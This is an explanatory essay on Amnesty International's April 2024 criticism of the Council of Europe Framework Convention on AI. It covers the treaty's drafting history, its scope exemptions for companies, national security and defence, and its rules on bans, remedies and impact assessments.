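# Amnesty International's criticism of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

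## How the treaty was drafted and what was in dispute, 2019 to March 2024

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. It aims to keep AI systems, from design to retirement, in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May 2024. On 11 April, Amnesty International had asked for extensive changes to the draft in a nine-page submission, *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024). Amnesty wanted the treaty to bind private companies directly, cover national security and defence, ban some uses of AI outright, and give people harmed by AI stronger remedies. Governments had been arguing over most of these points since 2022, and their negotiators had finished the text four weeks before Amnesty's submission.

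### The institutions and the procedure

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states are members. The EU can pass laws that apply directly in its member states, such as the AI Act. The Council of Europe cannot, so its committees draft treaties that each state decides whether to ratify. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member has joined and which the European Court of Human Rights enforces. States outside Europe can join some of the others, such as the Budapest Convention on cybercrime.

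A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves much of the detail to later agreements and national law. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, the Icelandic parliamentarian who reported on the AI treaty for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, accepted that this explained much of the draft's abstract wording, but not all of it. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she pointed out that the Council's framework convention on national minorities refers to individual rights, whereas the AI draft turned rights such as privacy into "principles".

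A committee of government representatives negotiates a draft treaty and submits it to the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's governing body. The ministers ask the Parliamentary Assembly, whose members sit in national parliaments, for an opinion. This vote is required, and Agence Europe called it "indispensable" in *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*, but the Assembly cannot amend the text. The Ministers' Deputies then examine the draft, and the Committee of Ministers adopts it. The negotiators submitted their draft of the AI convention on 15 March 2024, the ministers passed it to the Assembly on 20 March, and the Assembly promised an opinion in April.

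### From a feasibility study to ten rounds of talks

Work began in 2019 with a preparatory committee, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which was to examine whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. In October 2020, before CAHAI had finished its feasibility study, the Assembly called for a binding instrument addressed to "all stakeholders", including companies. CAHAI completed the study that year and in 2021 sent a questionnaire to governments, business, academics and civil society, according to the Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*. According to *AI policy, message delivered* (2021), an article by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), 234 of the 260 responses came from organisations based in Europe. CAHAI delivered its proposed elements for a treaty in December 2021.

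The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022. Its mandate allowed for a binding instrument "of a transversal character", meaning one that applies across sectors, and also called for something "conducive to innovation". Critics of a narrow treaty later relied on the first phrase, while states worried about burdens on industry could cite the second.

The CAI met ten times between April 2022 and March 2024. The Council of Europe's 46 member states each had a vote, and eleven non-member states took part without one. Seven were from the Americas: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay. The other four were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. At the CAI's first reading of a draft, in September 2022, the EU had not yet agreed a negotiating mandate, so the Commission and the 27 EU states could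 only ask questions and could not take an official position on the provisions. The EU agreed the mandate that November, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024).

That first text, the "zero draft", went further than any later draft by naming particular practices as candidates for prohibition, among them certain kinds of social scoring and emotion recognition. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan called the scope "unclear and too broad" and the article on prohibitions too ambitious. Malta agreed that social scoring needed rules but thought they didn't belong in a treaty about a technology. By December 2023 the draft no longer named these practices, but it still required states to set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban. The March 2024 draft required states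 only to "assess the need" for one.

### Why observers were outside the room

Civil society groups with observer status could attend the CAI's plenary meetings but not the drafting group, where the states wrote the text. The CAI created this group in September 2022 and restricted it to potential Parties, meaning states and organisations that might join the treaty.

The published minutes, the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023), attribute the idea of a drafting group only to "some Delegations". Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, named the United States. Statewatch, in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, relayed Euractiv's report that Washington wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that the committee had taken no formal decision, and that the secretariat wrote one into the minutes under American pressure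 because the Council of Europe wanted the United States to sign. The official list of decisions, which the Council of Europe (2022) issued after the meeting, does include the drafting group. The two accounts of September 2022 contradict each other, but the contradiction matters less because the committee soon considered the question again, this time openly.

In January 2023 six observers, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Conference of International NGOs of the Council of Europe (CINGO), asked the CAI to let them join the drafting group, or at least observe it. Four member states' delegations supported closer observation, but the Chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, did not. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records his argument that involving outsiders in treaty-making had never meant opening every step to them, and that they had already had a large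 part in CAHAI's work. He offered to hold a plenary before and after every drafting session, and to send observers the new wording, with reasons, within days, in time for them to propose changes. The committee upheld its decision to exclude them from the drafting group.

The arrangement was defensible in principle, since governments bargain more freely in private and observers would still see each text before it was final. *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) argued that it was contrary to the CAI's own terms of reference, which asked for an inclusive consultation process. The safeguard for observers then failed on the most important clause, the treaty's scope. Ævarsdóttir attended several plenaries for the Assembly but, like the NGOs, could not enter the drafting group. She said the group settled the compromise on scope at the very last stage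 and brought it to the plenary "with no time for meaningful analysis and debate".

Ævarsdóttir was hardly neutral, having argued throughout for the widest possible scope. Jan Kleijssen, who had directed the Council's work on the information society until January 2023, also criticised the move away from the original multi-stakeholder model, and he too had wanted a stronger text. Letting observers into the room would probably not have changed the result, since they had no vote and the governments that wanted a narrower treaty had more leverage.

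### Private companies: options A, B and C, and what replaced them

The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023 still contained three rival versions of the article on scope.

Under Option A, the treaty would apply to any activity in the life cycle of an AI system with the "potential to interfere with human rights", democracy or the rule of law, whether a government or a company carried it out.

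Option B applied the treaty in full only to public authorities and entities acting on their behalf. For other private entities, each Party would undertake "to take appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".

Option C's opening sentence on scope was nearly identical to Option A's, but the two options differed in two clauses meant for a later chapter. Under Option C, a Party would have to take all appropriate measures, including legislation, to make public authorities comply. For private entities, it would only have to take steps to address risks and impacts "progressively", with no deadline.

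The next plenary, in January 2024, ended in stalemate. Before the last one, in March, delegations received a version with new opt-out clauses. Under the stricter clause, the treaty would cover companies by default. A state could exclude them by declaration only on strict conditions, and would still have to take appropriate steps against the risks they created. Ævarsdóttir preferred Option A but could have accepted this clause, because she expected only a minority of states to opt out.

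The March 2024 draft dropped the default. Every Party must address the risks and impacts of private companies' AI "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the treaty. It then declares whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each state can therefore choose something close to Option A or Option B. Ævarsdóttir called the system "à la carte". As part of the same bargain, states accepted a duty to report periodically on what they do about private companies.

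The options on national security narrowed in a similar way. One wording in the December draft would have let a state restrict the treaty's application where an activity was "necessary to protect essential national security interests", so others could at least question whether it was necessary. Another left that judgment to the state, and two more did not require states to apply the treaty to such activities, provided they respected international law. The March draft took national security activities out of scope, on the understanding that states would conduct them in line with international law, and dropped the word "essential". The text had excluded national defence from the start, because the Council of Europe's founding Statute puts defence outside its remit. Japan had nevertheless asked in 2022 whether anyone could clearly separate military from civilian purposes at the design stage,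 when most AI systems can serve both.

### The case for a narrower treaty

At the September 2022 meeting, some delegations, especially those from outside Europe, asked the CAI to stop approaching the treaty from a European point of view if it was to be global. Other delegations warned against burdening innovation and duplicating existing human rights law, and some proposed focusing on public authorities. Switzerland wanted the text to reflect the different responsibilities of governments and private actors, which did not go as far as excluding companies.

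According to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that covered private companies. Of the five, only the United Kingdom had a vote. But the United States had leverage because, as CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* noted in March, a treaty without it would have lost much of its reach. Global reach was the treaty's main selling point, and Ævarsdóttir counted it among the draft's chief merits.

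Critics responded in an open letter to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, that if the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States could make an exception for itself without asking every other country to give up safeguards. Canadian groups told their own government that the same rules should apply to everyone and warned that a carve-out might put data transfers from the EU at risk, according to CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs*. The argument to Blinken seems stronger. An opt-out along those lines was under consideration days before the negotiations ended. It would have accommodated the United States, but required it to opt out publicly, and full coverage would have remained the rule for everyone else.

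### Who objected before Amnesty

Civil society observers had been writing to the negotiators since the CAI's first meeting. On 4 July 2023 eleven organisations sent the Chair a letter, which EDRi published in *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*. They asked for a treaty with no blanket exemptions for defence or national security, and with public impact assessments, criteria for prohibiting unacceptable systems, effective redress and independent oversight. They also regretted their exclusion from the drafting group.

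About a hundred organisations, along with individual academics and experts, signed ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) on 5 March. Their two demands were that the convention cover the public and private sectors equally and that negotiators reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. One signatory was EUROMIL, a European association of military unions.

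Official bodies also raised concerns during the final round of talks. On 11 March the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, criticised the draft for setting no red lines and for its "largely declarative" provisions, which it expected states to apply in divergent ways. It added that limiting the treaty to public authorities would contradict the CAI's mandate. Two days later the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights asked that any exemption have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The Commissioner also asked for clear criteria for bans and a right to human review of automated decisions.

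The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer throughout, spoke on 14 March, at the end of the last plenary. It welcomed the possibility of lodging complaints and the references to public consultation, but it had more criticisms than praise. It argued that the national security exemption created an unnecessary gap, because existing human rights treaties already let states restrict rights on that ground, subject to conditions. It also objected to the unequal treatment of companies, to weak oversight, and to phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate", which it thought would make the duties hard to enforce.

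### Amnesty's part before April 2024

Amnesty was not among the eleven listed signatories of the July 2023 letter, although Müller, in *Battle in Strasbourg*, invited further endorsements until 10 July. Nor did it sign the open letter of 5 March. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists Human Rights Watch as a CAI observer, but not Amnesty. Amnesty was also not among the six more organisations that the CAI admitted in September 2022 and January 2023, and it did not contribute to the 2022 compilation of comments on the zero draft.

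Amnesty International did have contact with the Council of Europe. In February 2023 it sent recommendations on the Council's future to the Icelandic presidency, and its *Submission for the Consultation on the 4th Council of Europe Summit* (2023) says it had been directly involved in the Council's work for many years. On AI, however, its European work had focused on the EU's AI Act. An annex to the April 2024 submission lists fifteen of Amnesty International's relevant publications and campaigns. Two are joint statements on the AI Act, and none are about the Council of Europe treaty.

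The April submission may not have been Amnesty's only intervention. The 2021 consultation drew 260 answers, the American and Canadian letters had their own signatories, and Amnesty's national sections can act separately. The negotiators had finished by 11 April, so Amnesty addressed the two bodies that still had the draft before them, the Assembly and the Committee of Ministers. Ævarsdóttir received the submission that day, and her report to the Assembly is dated 16 April.

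## Amnesty's April 2024 objections to what the treaty leaves out

Amnesty International timed its submission for the Assembly's spring session, which opened on 15 April 2024, and wanted its changes included in a revised text.

The submission welcomes the treaty and then makes nine groups of demands. In most of them, Amnesty International cites an article of the draft, explains the problem and lists what the treaty should require instead. Amnesty did not draft replacement clauses, but CINGO, the NGO conference that had observed the negotiations, sent the Assembly concrete amendments, according to Ævarsdóttir. One annex to the submission lists Amnesty's publications and campaigns, and another gives minimum recommendations for AI rules at any level, from local to global. Some of these recommendations go well beyond the treaty's subject matter, such as requiring online platforms to get users'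 consent before profiling them to choose what they see.

Two of the nine groups concern whose AI systems and which uses the treaty covers. Most of the disputed clauses are in Article 3, which covers AI activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 33 adds a rule for federal states.

### Private companies

In the draft that the Committee of Ministers sent to the Assembly, Article 3(1)(a) requires each Party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. A company that runs a welfare-fraud detection system under a government contract is therefore fully covered.

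For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" from their AI, declare how it will do so, and report on its measures within two years of joining. A Party cannot avoid this duty by entering a reservation, and it may not use the clause to cut back its existing human rights obligations. But it can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to these companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead. Those chapters contain most of the treaty's substance, covering transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, privacy, remedies and risk assessment.

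Amnesty called this a major shortcoming, because companies lead most AI development, and asked for a treaty that would "directly apply to private actors". Such a treaty binds states, so it would not literally apply to companies directly. Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, contrasts it with the EU AI Act, which imposes duties on companies directly. In practice, Amnesty's demand would require every Party to impose the treaty's duties on companies through national law, much as Option A in the December 2023 draft would have done.

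Stoyanova also gives the best reason to doubt that covering companies is really optional. She argues that Article 3(1)(b) creates positive obligations, which are duties on a state to protect people from harm by others, including by acting before the harm occurs. On her reading, the two routes are hard to tell apart, because a state that applies the treaty's principles to companies still has wide discretion over how to do it, and a state that takes "other appropriate measures" still has to address the risks. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) partly supports her. According to the report, a Party must do more than acknowledge a risk and has to adopt or maintain measures of some kind.

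But the same paragraph allows those measures to be voluntary, with no new legislation. Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, a commentary from the International Commission of Jurists, point out that neither the treaty nor the explanatory report defines "other appropriate measures". The Assembly had already concluded in 2020 that companies' own ethical principles were not an adequate way to regulate AI.

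Existing human rights law does not fill the gap very precisely either. States that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights must already protect people from abuse by private parties, whatever they declare under the AI treaty. But Stoyanova explains that whether harm puts a state in breach of that duty depends partly on whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, and whether it could reasonably have done more. When she wrote, the European Court of Human Rights had decided cases on mass surveillance and facial recognition, but had not ruled on harm from an AI system of the kind the treaty addresses. Ævarsdóttir, by contrast, argued that because human rights law already requires states to protect people from companies, a treaty with a weaker rule for companies is inconsistent with it.

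"Optional coverage" therefore fairly describes Chapters II to VI, and Amnesty described that choice accurately. But it overstated the point by warning of "private sector exclusion", because every Party still has a duty to act. That duty is weak, though, if a government can meet it by endorsing an industry code.

### National security

Under Article 3(2), a Party does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The exemption is given on the "understanding" that such activities are consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions.

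Amnesty wanted states to justify exceptions case by case under the three-part test, which human rights courts apply to most restrictions of rights. A restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as national security, and be necessary and proportionate, meaning that it restricts the right no more than the aim requires. If an intelligence service wanted to withhold all information about an AI surveillance system from the people it monitored, the government would have to show why that system required such secrecy. Under Article 3(2), however, the treaty's duties do not apply if the system is merely related to national security.

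To show that the danger was real, Amnesty pointed to its own research on counter-terrorism powers in Europe, which it said governments had used to erode privacy, free expression and freedom of movement. It also cited two authorities, including Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, who had warned against a blanket national security exemption in March 2023. Her warning was about the EU AI Act, so it supports Amnesty's argument only by analogy.

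The other was the EU Court of Justice's October 2020 judgment in Case C-623/17. The court held that a national security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable" or free member states from complying with it. Amnesty asked the Council of Europe to follow this approach, but the judgment supports that request less than it seems, because the court was deciding whether states could avoid law that already bound them. It did not address what a new treaty should cover, which the governments negotiating it are free to decide.

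Defenders of the clause can reply that most of the three-part test applies anyway. According to the explanatory report, national security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, as existing treaties require. This passage was already in the 26 March draft of the report, but Amnesty did not discuss it, though it quoted other paragraphs of the draft. The report also limits the exemption. The treaty still covers ordinary policing, even against threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. It also covers "dual use" systems when they are used for purposes other than national security.

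The reply is weaker for countries outside Europe. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* had pointed out during the negotiations that the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind the United States, Canada or Japan, so the AI treaty would have to state the test itself for them to accept it in that form. The UN covenant on civil and political rights has similar conditions, but the Strasbourg court has no jurisdiction over those countries. CINGO proposed either leaving national security out of the treaty, so that courts would weigh it as they do in other cases, or naming it only as a ground for restrictions that pass the test.

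The reply also does not address what people lose when national security is exempt. They keep their existing rights, since the treaty's drafters did not intend to create new ones, but they lose the treaty's help in using them: documentation of the system, an assessment of its risks, a way to complain and an independent body to oversee compliance. These matter most where surveillance is secret, because people can hardly challenge a system they do not know about. The draft also does not define national security or name anyone to check a government's use of the label.

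Amnesty was therefore right to call the exemption a blanket one, even though human rights law continues to apply. Its alternative was also workable, since the Council of Europe's own modernised data protection convention, as Ævarsdóttir noted, covers national security while allowing exceptions. It is less certain how much more protection the test would provide. Babická and Giacomin, who favour it, acknowledge that the Strasbourg court has been inconsistent and has sometimes given governments wide latitude in security cases.

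### Defence and autonomous weapons

Article 3(4) is more absolute than the national security exemption: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Unlike that exemption, it does not refer to human rights law, although the explanatory report notes that international law still covers military AI.

Amnesty asked the Council of Europe to drop this exclusion and made four demands about autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention:

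- a ban on developing, producing, using or trading those that by their nature cannot operate under meaningful human control
- a ban on "anti-personnel" systems, which use sensors to profile people, target them and apply force to them, even with meaningful human control
- regulation of all other autonomous weapons
- a duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force

In support, Amnesty again quoted Ní Aoláin, who had warned that excluding defence would make the treaty "irrelevant to the human rights concerns that are of greatest relevance" in the region.

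The drafters copied the wording of the treaty's Article 3(4) from the Council of Europe's founding Statute. Amnesty's submission does not mention the Statute, so it does not address the objection that defence is outside the Council's remit.

Babická and Giacomin accept that weaponry, alliances and the conduct of military operations lie outside the Council's competence, but argue that human rights still apply to the military. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states suspend some of its guarantees in wartime, which would be pointless if the convention did not apply to war. They add that military technology is often put to civilian use later. This is a good argument for applying the treaty's general duties to, say, an army's recruitment software or its surveillance of civilians, but a much weaker one for Amnesty's four demands, which are about weaponry.

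*Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2023), from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, also called the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons the appropriate forum for negotiating weapons rules. It backed a "two-tier" approach, under which weapons completely outside human control would be unlawful and states would agree rules for the rest. This resembles Amnesty's first, third and fourth demands. The second goes further, because it would ban a whole class of weapons even with a human in charge.

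In the resolution, the Assembly invited governments to consider starting work at the Council of Europe if the UN talks failed to produce results within a reasonable time. The latest round of UN talks, in November 2026, was inconclusive. Countries agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the text and left open whether any rules would be binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states favoured a binding agreement.

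That strengthens Amnesty's case for looking beyond the UN forum, but it doesn't make the AI treaty a promising alternative. The United States also took part in the Strasbourg negotiations, and it would have been reluctant to accept binding weapons rules there too. Amnesty would have done better to separate its weapons demands from the more modest request that human rights safeguards cover other military uses of AI.

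### Research and development

Under Article 3(3), the treaty does not apply to research on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Amnesty warned that developers could build systems that violate rights by design, with nobody checking them until release, and could deploy harmful systems "under the guise of testing". It also objected that the draft did not make clear how to assess whether a test could interfere with rights. It wanted the treaty to cover every stage from conception to testing, and cited a 2020 UN report on governments and companies that try out experimental technologies on migrants and refugees at borders.

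The border example doesn't fit the objection very well, because a trial that scans or profiles real asylum seekers plainly could interfere with their rights, so the exception should bring it back under the treaty. The explanatory report also answers part of the first point. Once a system is available for use, it must "in principle" comply with the treaty, "including in regard to" its design and development. A developer who ignores human rights in the laboratory therefore takes a risk, though the treaty may not address the problem until the system is in use.

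Amnesty's objection about uncertainty was stronger. The developer may well be the first to judge whether a test could affect anyone's rights, and the draft sets no procedure for checking that judgment. The clause on private companies makes this worse because, even when a company's test falls under the treaty, its government only has to "address" the risks, unless it has chosen to apply the treaty's duties to the private sector.

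### Regional and local governments

Amnesty's remaining objection on scope concerned Article 33, the federal clause. In some federations, the national government has no power to make the regions legislate on certain matters. The clause allows a federal state to join the treaty on terms that respect this division of powers, provided the treaty applies to its central government. Where the regions are responsible, the central government only has to inform them of the treaty's provisions, recommend those provisions and encourage the regions to act.

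Amnesty argued that this would leave much public use of AI without accountability, because AI often causes harm locally. It cited the New York Police Department's use of facial recognition to find Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist. It contrasted the clause with the UN covenant on civil and political rights. The committee that monitors the covenant has stated that the covenant binds each state as a whole, and that a state can be responsible for the actions of its national, regional and local authorities.

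The objection is sound but applies to fewer states than Amnesty implied. The clause covers only federal states that claim it through a reservation when they sign or ratify. Amnesty cited the paragraph about encouraging the regions without mentioning this step. Everywhere else, "public authority" includes regional and municipal bodies, according to the explanatory report. The drafters also had a precedent in the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and wanted as many states as possible to be able to join. Still, the gap could be large for a country such as the United States, where much policing is local.

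### One facial recognition system, four users

If a city police force, an intelligence service, an army and a supermarket all bought the same facial recognition system, with the same error rate, the treaty would treat the four buyers differently.

| User | Clause | Under the March 2024 draft | Under Amnesty's changes to scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| City police | Article 3(1)(a), and possibly Article 33 | The full treaty applies, unless national security is at stake. A federal state with a reservation may only have to encourage compliance. | The full treaty applies at every level of government. |
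| Intelligence service | Article 3(2) | The state need not apply the treaty to national security work. Other human rights law still applies. | The treaty applies, and the state must justify each exception under the three-part test. |
| Army | Article 3(4) | Defence uses fall outside the treaty. Other international law still applies. | The treaty applies, with a ban if the system targets people and applies force to them. |
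| Supermarket | Article 3(1)(b) | The state must address the risks, either through the treaty's duties or through other measures. | The state must apply the treaty's duties to the supermarket. |

Suppose the system wrongly identifies someone as a wanted thief. If the police made the match, their government must have measures to document the system, give the person enough information to contest the decision where appropriate, and let them complain. If the supermarket made it, the person might have the same protections, or only a voluntary code for retailers, depending on what the government had declared. If the intelligence service falsely matched someone to a terrorism watchlist, none of the treaty's duties would apply, and the person might never learn of the match.

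The same cameras can also move between categories. If the supermarket starts scanning customers on behalf of the police, the full treaty applies under Article 3(1)(a). If the police use the system to protect national security, the government can invoke Article 3(2) for that use. Amnesty's changes would make these shifts matter much less, since the treaty's duties would apply to all four users from the start.

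Amnesty also wanted the treaty to ban public facial recognition outright. Without the changes to scope, Article 3 as drafted would not have required the ban to cover an intelligence service's national security work, and would have excluded the army's defence uses entirely.

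## Amnesty's April 2024 objections on bans, duties and remedies, and its comparison with the EU AI Act

The March 2024 draft would not have banned facial recognition or any other use of AI by name, even with the widest possible scope. Amnesty's remaining objections were about what the treaty requires of states where it applies. Most of the disputed duties are in Articles 14 to 16, which cover remedies, procedural safeguards and risk management.

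### Bans

Article 16(4) of the March 2024 draft requires each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the draft explanatory report, each Party decides which uses are incompatible and whether they call for a ban or a milder measure.

Amnesty International called this approach inadequate. It wanted the treaty and AI laws generally to prohibit:

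- facial recognition in public places, and other biometric technology that enables mass or discriminatory surveillance
- the scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- biometric categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as ethnicity, and emotion recognition
- predictive policing, whether it forecasts crimes by person, place or time
- social scoring
- tools that profile migrants as security risks or forecast migration in order to stop it
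- exports of AI systems that are incompatible with human rights

Amnesty cited the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights in support. In a November 2023 letter on the EU AI Act, the Commissioner had backed bans on several of these practices, including emotion recognition, untargeted scraping and tools that predict whether individuals will commit crimes. But Amnesty went further than the Commissioner in calling for an outright ban on remote biometric recognition in public places. The Commissioner's 2021 report asked only for a moratorium until authorities could show that the technology met privacy standards and had no serious problems with accuracy or discrimination.

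Article 16(4) is also less permissive when read with Article 4, which requires every Party to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations. A government that found a practice incompatible with those obligations would therefore have to do more than assess it. The real weakness is that governments need not reach the same conclusion. One Party could ban emotion recognition at its borders, another could use it on every asylum seeker, and both could say they had made the required assessment. Ævarsdóttir sympathised with the critics on this point, noting that the draft explanatory report gave no objective criteria and no example of a prohibited use.

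### Remedies

Article 14 requires "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations that result from AI, to the extent that a Party's international obligations already require them. Each Party must have measures to document systems that could "significantly affect human rights" and to give the information to authorised bodies. The people affected receive it only "where appropriate and applicable". Those people must also have an effective way to complain to "competent authorities".

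Amnesty International argued that the condition on access to information put the right to a remedy at risk. It welcomed the right to complain as a first step, but wanted people to have a remedy against both the state and the organisation using the AI system. It also asked for explanations of AI-supported decisions, access to courts as well as other bodies, and a right for public interest organisations to help victims and bring cases on their own initiative.

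Amnesty did not discuss two protections already in the draft. Article 14(2)(b) requires the information to be sufficient for people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", which comes fairly close to a right to an explanation. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects people's rights. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) gives human review of the decision as an example of such a safeguard.

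But the same document shows how much these clauses leave to governments. Each Party judges whether a system's effect is "significant" and what "substantially informed" means. It may withhold information for reasons of public order, security or other important public interests, within the limits of human rights law. Public interest organisations can complain only if domestic law lets them. Amnesty's objection to "where appropriate and applicable" is therefore well founded. The draft does not say who decides when disclosure is appropriate, and in practice the authority whose decision the person wants to challenge may be the first to judge.

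### Registers and impact assessments

Amnesty International objected that the draft did not require public access to the documentation under Article 14, and did not specify what it should contain or whether the developer, the deployer or an authority had to produce it. Amnesty wanted each Party to run a public database where developers would register themselves and their systems, including during testing, and every public or private deployer would register its use of them.

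The Council of Europe's Assembly had already recommended in 2020, as Ævarsdóttir recalled, that states keep a register of all AI applications in policing and criminal justice. Amnesty's version was far broader, since its only threshold was an impact on human rights. A small firm that used software to sort job applications might have had to register, and Amnesty did not discuss the cost. Its case was much stronger for public authorities, because people can't avoid their decisions by going elsewhere.

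Article 16(1) requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI. Article 16(2) lists what those measures "should" do, such as considering the views of affected people "where appropriate". Amnesty wanted two firmer duties instead. Companies that develop AI would have to carry out human rights due diligence, as described in the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. They would continually find and address the harm their products and supply chains do to people's rights. Deployers would have to publish an impact assessment before each deployment, covering whether AI was appropriate for the task at all, who might be harmed, and how the deployer would reduce the harm.

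Article 16 doesn't guarantee anything like this. The draft explanatory report allows a Party to assess risk "at regulatory level", by sorting systems into categories, instead of requiring each organisation to examine its own system. A government could therefore classify welfare software as risky without requiring any welfare office to check how its own model affects applicants. Amnesty identified a real gap here and proposed a specific way to fill it.

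### "Principles" and "seek to ensure"

Chapter III of the draft sets out "general common principles" such as dignity, transparency, equality and privacy. Amnesty International wanted obligations to protect rights instead, and wanted the chapter to cover more rights, including free expression, asylum, fair trial and social protection. It also wanted the treaty to address harm beyond a Party's borders, such as labour exploitation in the development of AI.

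This objection gives too much weight to the chapter's title. Most of the chapter's articles say that each Party "shall adopt or maintain measures", which is binding language, and Article 4 already covers every human right that binds a Party, whether or not Chapter III names it. Listing asylum or social protection would only have drawn governments' attention to those rights.

Amnesty has a better case when it objects to the convention's weak verbs. Article 16(3) requires measures that "seek to ensure" that states adequately address harm from AI, so a government could comply even if its measures failed. Article 15(2), on telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, includes both "seek to ensure" and "as appropriate for the context". Amnesty said such phrases left the duties vague, with no criteria or required steps, and that the convention's deference to domestic law would encourage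 states to carry on as before.

According to the draft explanatory report, the treaty's wording is general because Parties need flexibility, since their legal systems differ and AI has an extremely wide variety of uses. A Party can comply through new legislation, existing laws, court decisions, official guidance or a mix of these. Ævarsdóttir accepted that this flexibility would make it easier for countries with different legal traditions to join. A treaty that prescribed one kind of database or one complaints procedure would have forced many of them to rewrite their laws first, and some would have stayed out.

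That justifies leaving states a choice of methods, but not lowering the result they have to achieve. A duty to "ensure" something still lets each country decide how to meet it, and the drafters used that verb in Articles 4, 8 and 9. Ævarsdóttir saw no reason why the duty to protect democratic institutions should be weaker than the duty to protect human rights. CINGO proposed replacing "seek to ensure" with "ensure" in the key provisions, which was more useful to a drafter than Amnesty's general request for clear and binding language.

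Amnesty objected to the treaty's references to domestic law but did not address the draft explanatory report's answer that these references count only where domestic law protects human rights better than international law does. But the phrase "adopt or maintain" expressly lets a Party rely on measures it already has, so a government could join the treaty and change very little.

### A treaty and a regulation

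The EU AI Act applies directly, so a software company in Lisbon has duties under it without the Portuguese parliament first turning them into national law. Authorities can fine the company if it breaches those duties.

Under the treaty, people rely on whatever measures their government has in place to carry out its duties. If a Party does too little, the other Parties can raise the matter in the treaty's follow-up body, the Conference of the Parties, but its recommendations are not binding. Nobody can sue a government at the European Court of Human Rights for breaking the AI treaty, although people can still bring cases there under the European Convention on Human Rights.

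The treaty has a wider reach than the EU AI Act, which the European Commission noted in 2025 covers systems on the EU market or in use in the EU. During the negotiations, eight organisations, not including Amnesty, argued in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI* that the two texts should complement each other. They wrote that the ministries working on the Act were mainly regulating a market, while those working on the treaty were responsible for fundamental rights.

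### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty's submission lists its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* among its relevant research but does not apply the treaty to the case the report describes. The report is about a model that the Dutch tax authorities introduced in 2013 to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores.

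When a family received a high score, its payments stopped immediately and its file went to a civil servant, who could not see what information had produced the score. Officials asked parents for more evidence but often would not tell them what was missing. The authorities could reclaim the full amount, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature. Poorer families tended to owe more, because the state had covered up to 96% of their childcare costs. If parents with a fraud label had to repay more than €3,000, the authorities assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence and refused to let them pay in instalments.

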